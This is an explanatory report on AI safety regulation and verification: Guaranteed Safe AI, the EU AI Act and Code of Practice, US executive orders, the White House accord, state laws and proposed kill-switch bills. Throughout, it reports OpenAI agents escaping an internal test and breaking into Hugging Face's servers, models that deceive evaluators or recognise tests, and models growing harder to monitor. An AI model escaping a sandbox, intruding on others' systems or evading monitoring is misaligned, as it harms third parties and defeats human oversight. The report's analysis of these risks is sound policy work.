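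Rice's theorem (1953) extends Turing's result. No procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They argue that a superintelligence could run any program, so a containment procedure that had to foresee harm in every case would need to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

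The mathematics is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. For example, a student can prove that a program that only adds two numbers and prints the result will finish. A regulator also doesn't need a checker that always gives an answer. It could reject every system whose developer failed to supply a valid proof, and accept that this would exclude some safe systems.

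People have also proved that some useful software meets its specification. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years. Engineers wrote seL4 with a proof in mind, whereas a frontier model gets its behaviour from training, which sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose and nobody can read like a program. This makes a similar proof for a frontier model extremely difficult in practice, though not logically impossible.

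### Guaranteed Safe AI

One research programme tries to avoid this obstacle by proving things about an AI's proposed actions instead of about the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system of this kind has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

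For example, an AI might design the program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin pump. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change blood sugar, with a range to cover differences between patients. The specification might require the daily chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million. The pump would accept the program only if the AI supplied a proof with it and the verifier approved that proof.

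Mathematical proof is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI. A proof may be very hard to find, but a small program can check it mechanically, and people can examine that program line by line. A deceptive AI could still propose a dangerous program, but it could not get a false proof past a correct checker. Evaluation awareness would not matter either, because the proof covers what the program does whether or not anyone is watching.

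The weak point is the world model. Let *ε* be the bound that the verifier has proved, and let *δ* be the chance that the real world falls outside the model. Then

probability of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is one in a thousand, the safety case can only limit the chance of failure to about one in a thousand. A longer proof cannot reduce *δ*, which depends on how well people understand the world. The proof for seL4 assumed that the processor worked as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let programs obtain data they should not have been able to access. The proof was still valid, but it did not cover this kind of leak.

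Progress since 2024 has helped most with proofs. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which should make the verifier's part of the scheme easier. Gross and colleagues also showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that understanding a model's internal workings can shorten a proof about its accuracy, though their models were tiny and only picked the largest of a few numbers. The British government research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed for well-defined tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. Casper and Mindermann still list specification and verification among the unsolved research problems.

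Mathematical proof looks promising for systems such as a pump or a power grid, and it could make some parts of AI oversight much stronger. For instance, a developer might prove that a piece of software will not release a command until two people have approved it. Proving that an agent is safe is far harder when it has a browser, a bank account and permission to write its own code, because the world model used in the proof would have to include other people's computers and the people who use them.

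### Writing down "humans are not sidelined"

Writing the specification is even harder when the aim is to protect humanity's place in the world. A verifier can check only properties that are stated mathematically, and no one has yet stated "humans are not sidelined" that way.

One candidate specification is that labour's share of income must never fall below 50 per cent. A government could satisfy this by paying people high wages for work that affects nothing. The specification would also rule out a society in which people had chosen to live on dividends and still controlled their government. Another candidate is that a person must approve every important public decision, but an official could satisfy this by approving a thousand recommendations a day without reading them. In both cases, the AI could meet the specification while people lost the influence it was supposed to protect.

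A better version might require that people could reverse any decision they had handed to AI, which is closer to what most people mean by being in charge. But checking this would require the world model to predict what would happen if millions of people changed their minds, including whether they would still have the skills to take the work back and whether the AI had influenced what they wanted. No existing science can make that prediction with a useful bound on the error.

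People also disagree about the goal. Some would gladly let a machine set tax policy if it did the job well, while others would see that as exactly the outcome to prevent. Mathematicians can't settle this disagreement with a proof. Even an agreed specification for each system might not protect society as a whole, because gradual disempowerment can happen while every system provably obeys its owner.

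Altman and Brockman of OpenAI argue that humans could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If so, a proof that an AI follows human intentions would not prove that humans remain in charge, because people might no longer understand what they were approving.

### Whether a guarantee is too much to ask

Many people would say that the search for a guarantee is misguided, because no technology comes with one. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and vaccines occasionally harm the people who receive them. Neither would exist if governments had required proof of safety in advance. Delay also causes deaths if AI would have found treatments in time to prevent them. A standard that no developer can meet is also suspect, because demanding a guarantee may then amount to a ban.

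As with bridges, the objection is a reason not to demand proof of safety, but regulators can still demand a limit on the probability of failure. They already set such limits and make them stricter as the potential harm increases. Under the aviation guidance, a failure that significantly reduces safety margins may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion. It seems reasonable to hold a system that could end humanity's control of its future to a standard at least as strict as the one for an airliner's rudder.

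The case for a stricter standard depends mainly on irreversibility. Cars became safer because people studied crashes and changed the cars, but a society that has lost control of its AI systems may not get the chance to build a corrected version. In an argument relayed on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, the security researcher Sean Heelan wrote that laboratories should train agents only if they can guarantee that doing so will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Mowshowitz replied that some interference is acceptable if OpenAI can easily pay for the damage and does pay, but he thought unbounded damage would be very different.

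Whether a company should wait for certainty about a system's safety can depend on whether it can reverse a release, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that releasing a system is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. Suppose instead that the company waits a year, which lowers the benefit to 90, but learns for certain whether the system is safe and releases it only if it is. The expected value is then 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, so waiting is much better. If the company could withdraw an unsafe system after a loss of only 50, releasing it at once would be worth 92.5 and waiting would be a mistake.

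Sceptics can fairly reply that, in this example, if a year's research taught the company nothing, waiting would be worth only 35.5, less than immediate release. A pause is therefore hard to justify on these grounds unless people use it to learn something or to make failures easier to reverse. The 5 per cent chance of an unsafe system is also an assumption. Someone who puts it at one in a million will see little reason to wait, and nobody has the data to prove them wrong.

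But nobody has the data to prove that person right either, and the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to take the risk, because other people would share the losses. A reasonable rule would let a developer proceed where failures are small enough to repair, and require a credible bound on the risk in all other cases. Nuclear regulators can enforce such a rule because a reactor cannot legally run without their permission. OpenAI has left open who would enforce its proposed limits and what part governments might play.

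## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest binding law now in force on general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents. Unlike the operator of a nuclear reactor, a developer doesn't need permission before it trains or sells a model, but it must assess the risks itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can then question the developer, test the model and, in extreme cases, require the developer to withdraw it from the European market.

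The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recount in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them.

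### Which models carry the strictest duties

The strictest duties fall on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The amount of computation is a crude sign of danger, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts, who can issue one by simple majority.

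Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model from theft and tampering.

The Act doesn't state how much risk is acceptable or how many tests are enough. Those details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 requires developers who don't follow it to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

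### What signatories of the Code promise

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Most AI legislation does not name loss of control, which the chapter defines as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes it lists include deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and models that improve other models.

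A signatory must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model before release, and normally let independent outsiders evaluate the model. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Companies once adopted several of these practices by choice, and following them is now a way to meet a legal duty. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it now has to justify the result to an authority that can fine it.

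However, each signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, which an aircraft maker cannot do, and then reports whether it has met them. The Commission can challenge lax criteria, but nobody has yet worked out what strict criteria would be for an agent that might escape.

Signatories to the Code also have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten to report a death. Each period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until the 20th. A five-day deadline would therefore have expired on the 25th, twelve days after the attack ended.

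Arab48 (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories that August. All these developers remain bound by the Act if they sell models in Europe.

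### The Commission's powers and its record so far

The Commission can request documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself if they are insufficient, and then require the developer to reduce a risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, on how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints outside experts to examine them. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

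The Commission's strongest power is its control over which AI models can stay on the market. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). Cornelißen writes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

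The table gives the main steps up to early December.

| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Late August | Sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and more than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data |
| 9 October | Called a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents, on whether people can still monitor new models, and on AI that improves itself |
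| 6 November | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins |

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents some of the companies that have to deal with the AI Office.

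In October several outlets reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Those requests may well be the August letters, since they cover the same subjects. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described only an initial request and a second round of questions.

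Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) ("Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI incidents"). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. In its second round of questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

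These are sensible questions, but the Commission was asking them almost four months after the Hugging Face attack. By early December it had announced no evaluation of a model, no restriction and no fine under the rules for general-purpose models. (On 2 December it sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about apps that create fake nude images, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).) Four months is not long for a new regulator, which has reason to avoid decisions that a court would overturn, but an AI agent can do a great deal in that time.

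### Models in testing and models kept in-house

The Hugging Face breach also exposed a dispute about what the Act covers. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so some lawyers think the Act did not apply to them.

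According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI"), a Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but argues that they do if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend to run such a test, but its agents attacked real servers. A court might therefore have to decide whether the developer's plan or the result determines which rule applies.

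The official's reading is reasonable, but it would make the Act apply only after an agent had escaped. The Act could then punish a developer for a weak sandbox, but it could not require a better one beforehand. This gap in coverage is smaller for models that a company later sells, because Article 55 covers risks from development and the Code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. It is largest for an experimental model that the company never intends to release.

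A company may also use a finished model only in-house, perhaps to write code or help design the next model. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, suggests that the duties do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. It would be hard to call a model purely internal if it runs part of a public chatbot. The question is more difficult when a model only does research for its successor. This is one of the most important cases for loss of control, because a developer may use its most capable agents for such research months before anyone outside the company sees them.

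Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission had little choice but to exclude these uses. But an army could give an AI agent control of weapons or a command network without any of the Act's safeguards, and losing control of that agent could be catastrophic.

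### Forty staff and one market

Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each of the 40 cost €200,000 a year, which is probably a high estimate for a public body, they would cost €8 million a year in total. Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on the outside evaluation it announced with Accenture.

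The AI Office can get help from others, including its scientific panel and experts it appoints for particular evaluations. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, which may be more useful than several extra inspectors, since some OpenAI employees saw warning signs weeks before the July breach. In September the Commission was still building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it depends heavily on what developers choose to measure.

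The Act is also limited by geography, although it reaches further than most laws. It applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received questions.

The European Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model applies only to the European market. The Commission could ask a developer to reduce a risk that arises in training, and fine it for refusing, but it has no way to stop a training run in Texas or Shenzhen. A company that found the rules too burdensome could stop selling in Europe and carry on elsewhere. A recall would not retrieve copies of published model weights that people had already downloaded, or stop an agent that had escaped onto rented servers.

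Timing would also be a problem, because the usual sequence of questions, answers and evaluation takes months, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

### How large a fine would have to be

A fine can still prevent harm if it deters developers from causing it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual revenue, which is $0.6 billion for a company with revenue of $20 billion, roughly OpenAI's annual rate at the end of 2025. OpenAI reportedly plans to spend $856 billion on computing through 2030, and the fine would be 0.07 per cent of that sum.

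Revenue may be a fairer comparison, because the cap rises with it. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales for a company of any size, so OpenAI's maximum fine would grow only in proportion to its sales.

Suppose a company can release a model six weeks early by breaking a rule, and that doing so earns it an extra $1 billion in profit. If it expects a 50% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is $0.3 billion, so breaking the rule is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make it unprofitable. In the earlier table of two companies deciding whether to pause, the Commission could supply the outside penalty that makes pausing worthwhile for both, but the present maximum fine may be too small.

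Exclusion from Europe would hurt a developer more than a fine. If the same company earned a fifth of its revenue there, it would lose $4 billion a year in sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine. Developers also care about their reputations, and few want a public finding that they broke a safety law. The Commission has also been willing to penalise large American firms. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, etailment reports.

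A ban would harm European hospitals, banks and software firms, which would lose the model at the same time as the developer lost its customers. The more they depend on the model, the harder a ban will be to impose. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also suggests that enforcement could worsen an already tense relationship with American AI companies. The power to ban a model is still useful, but these drawbacks make it a less believable threat except in an emergency.

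### Whether flexible duties can keep up

Virkkunen calls the Act a "clear, risk-based and durable framework" in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and according to Arab48 she has defended its ability to keep pace with the technology. There is a good argument for this view. The Act's duty to use state-of-the-art methods becomes more demanding as those methods improve, while a list of particular tests would already be out of date. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new act of parliament, and experts can revise the Code. When agents began breaking into other companies' systems, the AI Office could ask about it under rules that lawmakers had agreed before anyone had seen this happen.

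This flexibility helps only while the best available methods are good enough. If a model can recognise every test that its evaluators know how to build, a developer might do state-of-the-art testing, find nothing and comply with the law, even though the testing was inadequate for that model.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act has a deeper problem, because it assumes that people can define an AI system's limits when they release it and that its risks will then stay fairly stable. Agents don't fit this assumption well. For example, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine business, and an improved version did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Nobody was harmed, but an evaluator who had tested it only in Anthropic's offices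 would have misjudged how it would behave at the newspaper.

Other critics mostly want the Commission to use the powers it has. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders, from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, which calls for the full range of measures up to removal from the market. The letter also points out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check. That seems the most useful proposal of all, since none of the other powers are worth much if the Commission has to wait for a newspaper to tell it what happened. (Two of the three people who wrote *Regulating AI Agents* work at The Future Society, one of the groups behind the letter, so these are not entirely independent criticisms.)

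Many companies complain that the Act is too burdensome. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to its main obligations because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. For a small firm that uses AI to sort job applications, the paperwork could well cost more than the software. The objection is weaker for frontier models, because a company that can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations can also afford evaluators. Delay is the more important problem for these models. If developers release their best models late in Europe or not at all, Europeans lose the benefits even though the models still exist elsewhere, and Europe's own developers may fall further behind.

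### Delayed rules and gradual disempowerment

An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, gave companies part of the delay they wanted. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product such as a medical device or a lift. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models in force.

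The delay therefore makes little difference to loss of control. It matters more for gradual disempowerment, because the postponed rules, which include a requirement for human oversight, cover areas where people are handing decisions to machines, including recruitment, credit, education, policing and the courts. A system that reaches the market before the new date will generally be exempt from these rules unless its developer later changes its design significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

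The rules for general-purpose models could in theory also cover gradual disempowerment. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, says systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole". The Code asks signatories to consider risks beyond the four it names, such as the concentration of power and threats to economic security and democratic processes. A determined regulator could argue that a model able to replace most office workers poses such a risk.

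It would then have to decide what the developer should do about it. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a threshold for this kind of displacement, and the companies' own frameworks don't either. Withdrawing one model would not help much if employers could switch to another.

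## United States law and the White House accord

Most frontier developers are based in the United States, where no federal law requires them to test a model for dangerous abilities or get permission to release it. Federal officials rely on voluntary agreements and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. A few states have passed binding laws.

### A review that companies may decline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before the developers share them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials are to use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to select the models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They cannot require developers to give them access to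 a model. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* quotes a clause under which nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, a much stronger earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May amid internal conflict.

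The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary version could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattack. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developer might therefore never qualify for review. The review comes shortly before release, which is too late if a model escapes while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

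### What officials can do with older powers

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic, a frontier developer, to withdraw its best models. On 12 June the Department of Commerce told the company that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would be subject to export controls, as Dasgupta (2026) reports in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic took both offline. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

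The government can therefore stop the release of a frontier model within days, which is more than the European Commission has yet done. But Anthropic disputed the reasons. According to *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* in The Indian Express, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible way to bypass one model's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. Anthropic stood to lose sales, so its account isn't neutral. Still, the administration had not published a standard for judging the evidence.

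Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether the government is acting on safety concerns or on a quarrel with a company. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company insisted on safeguards against the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Unlike the stock exchange's trading halt, Commerce's order had no trigger fixed in advance and did not apply to everyone. It also governed who could use two finished models, so it would not have prevented Anthropic from training a more dangerous one.

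The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, also has older powers to demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Such practices might include publishing a safety policy and then ignoring it. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete facial-recognition algorithms built with customers' pictures. Remedies like this come after the harm, and deletion works only if the owner still controls every copy of the model.

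The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI. That role is in tension with the investigation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes it due around the start of February 2027.

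### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. (His administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the title does not refer only to systems that surpass people.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company makes four commitments:

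1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. It will give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any faults.
3. It will have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. It will name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

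The first commitment covers loss of control better than the June order does, since it applies during training and describes almost exactly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant positive step that every major American laboratory had agreed to such controls. He has a point, because the accord probably adds more to the commitments of Meta and xAI than to those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised outside evaluators wide access.

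But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and no court can enforce it. Trump described it as morally binding. The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. None of the four commitments specifies a result that would require a company to stop.

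The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could help them agree to the joint pause in the earlier payoff table. But competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The companies may need a law before they can safely agree to a pause, even if they all want one.

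### What the states require

State laws bind developers regardless of what they have signed at the White House. Tam's *United States* gives the start dates of the main laws. The table also includes two California laws about the people who audit AI.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
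| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Go through a new process for validating auditors | Signed in autumn 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | Undergo an independent compliance audit every year | Audits begin in 2028 |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York gives them 72 hours. Both states can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for a repeat violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European Union's maximum fine equals 11 days of revenue.

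Neither California's SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official order a company to stop training or to withdraw a model, so California's attorney general had to ask a court for an injunction against OpenAI in November. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

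Under the state laws, a large developer in California can no longer quietly drop its framework or keep a serious incident to itself. But the company still largely decides what the framework contains. An auditor in Illinois may find that a developer has followed its policy even if the policy is weak.

Federal politicians have also tried repeatedly to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a larger bill, and a second attempt in the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*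 (2026) recounts. That effort had stalled in the courts by June. A developer that dislikes a state's rules therefore has some reason to wait and see whether they survive.

### How far AI could move before the first Illinois audit

The Illinois audits can begin in January 2028, thirteen months after December 2026. If the length of task an AI agent can complete keeps doubling every four months, slightly slower than the 3.6 months Faisal reported, it would grow by a factor of 2^(13/4), or about 9.5, over those thirteen months. An agent that can now complete a task that takes a human a 40-hour week could then complete one that takes about 380 hours, or nine and a half working weeks.

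The danger also depends on what an agent tries to do and who is watching it, so this growth does not mean that agents will be nine or ten times as dangerous. The trend may also slow down. If the doubling time were seven months, the same calculation would give growth of only 3.6 times. Developers will still have some duties until then, since California's law already applies.

The example does imply that lawmakers have commissioned an inspection of systems quite unlike any they have seen. METR's task suite cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. The first Illinois auditors might have to judge safeguards on agents that can do more than two months of work, and someone will need to build the tests before then. Annual audits are also far apart at this pace, since the horizon would grow eightfold between them. It would grow 2.8 times between audits held every six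 months, as a federal draft proposed in June.

A company can update its framework between audits, and Anthropic has often done so. A compliance audit can then confirm that the company is following the new version, but it can't show whether the update came in time.

### The argument about China and early rules

The administration's case for voluntary measures rests largely on competition. Its June order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a danger, and links security to keeping America ahead. A federal licence would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. The United States might then lose time and still face the same dangerous systems, built by a rival. The payoff table for two companies also applies to two countries, and no American regulator can penalise Beijing for continuing.

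There is also a good argument against writing rules too early. If Congress had put METR's time horizon into a statute in 2025, regulators would now be enforcing a number that METR can't measure reliably for the best models. Companies would have spent money complying with it, and changing it would take another act of Congress, whereas a voluntary scheme is easier to correct. Developers could also face many different state rules for the same model, and new companies would find it harder than OpenAI to pay for compliance.

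Critics reply that the companies have had enough time to regulate themselves. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House, in her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, a Republican working with her, said that developers should show they have done the necessary work before their systems are widely used. Others welcomed the June order but wanted it to have legal force. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to make the order's protections mandatory.

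Some critics also respond to the argument about China by saying that American companies that hurry ahead may be helping China catch up. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants to slow the AI race, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. He gives no direct evidence of theft, but it is plausible given RAND's finding that companies cannot stop the most capable state attackers.

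The government's chip policy makes its position harder to defend. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200, the chip concerned. But an administration that considers every month of its lead vital would presumably not have approved the sales.

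Competition with China is a serious objection to a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker objection to a 30-day review. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 19 per cent in 30 days. A developer would fall that far behind only if it did no other work during the review. A duty to report that an agent has escaped would slow a developer even less.

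### The bills that would let someone say stop

Several bills would give federal officials the stop authority that they now lack or can exercise only through export law. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) puts the bill's compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, including loss of control (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The largest would also need licensed outside auditors.

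On the same day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. In November, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release.

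| Bill | Who could intervene | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use | On finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, which could order a slowdown or shutdown | After certain catastrophic incidents |
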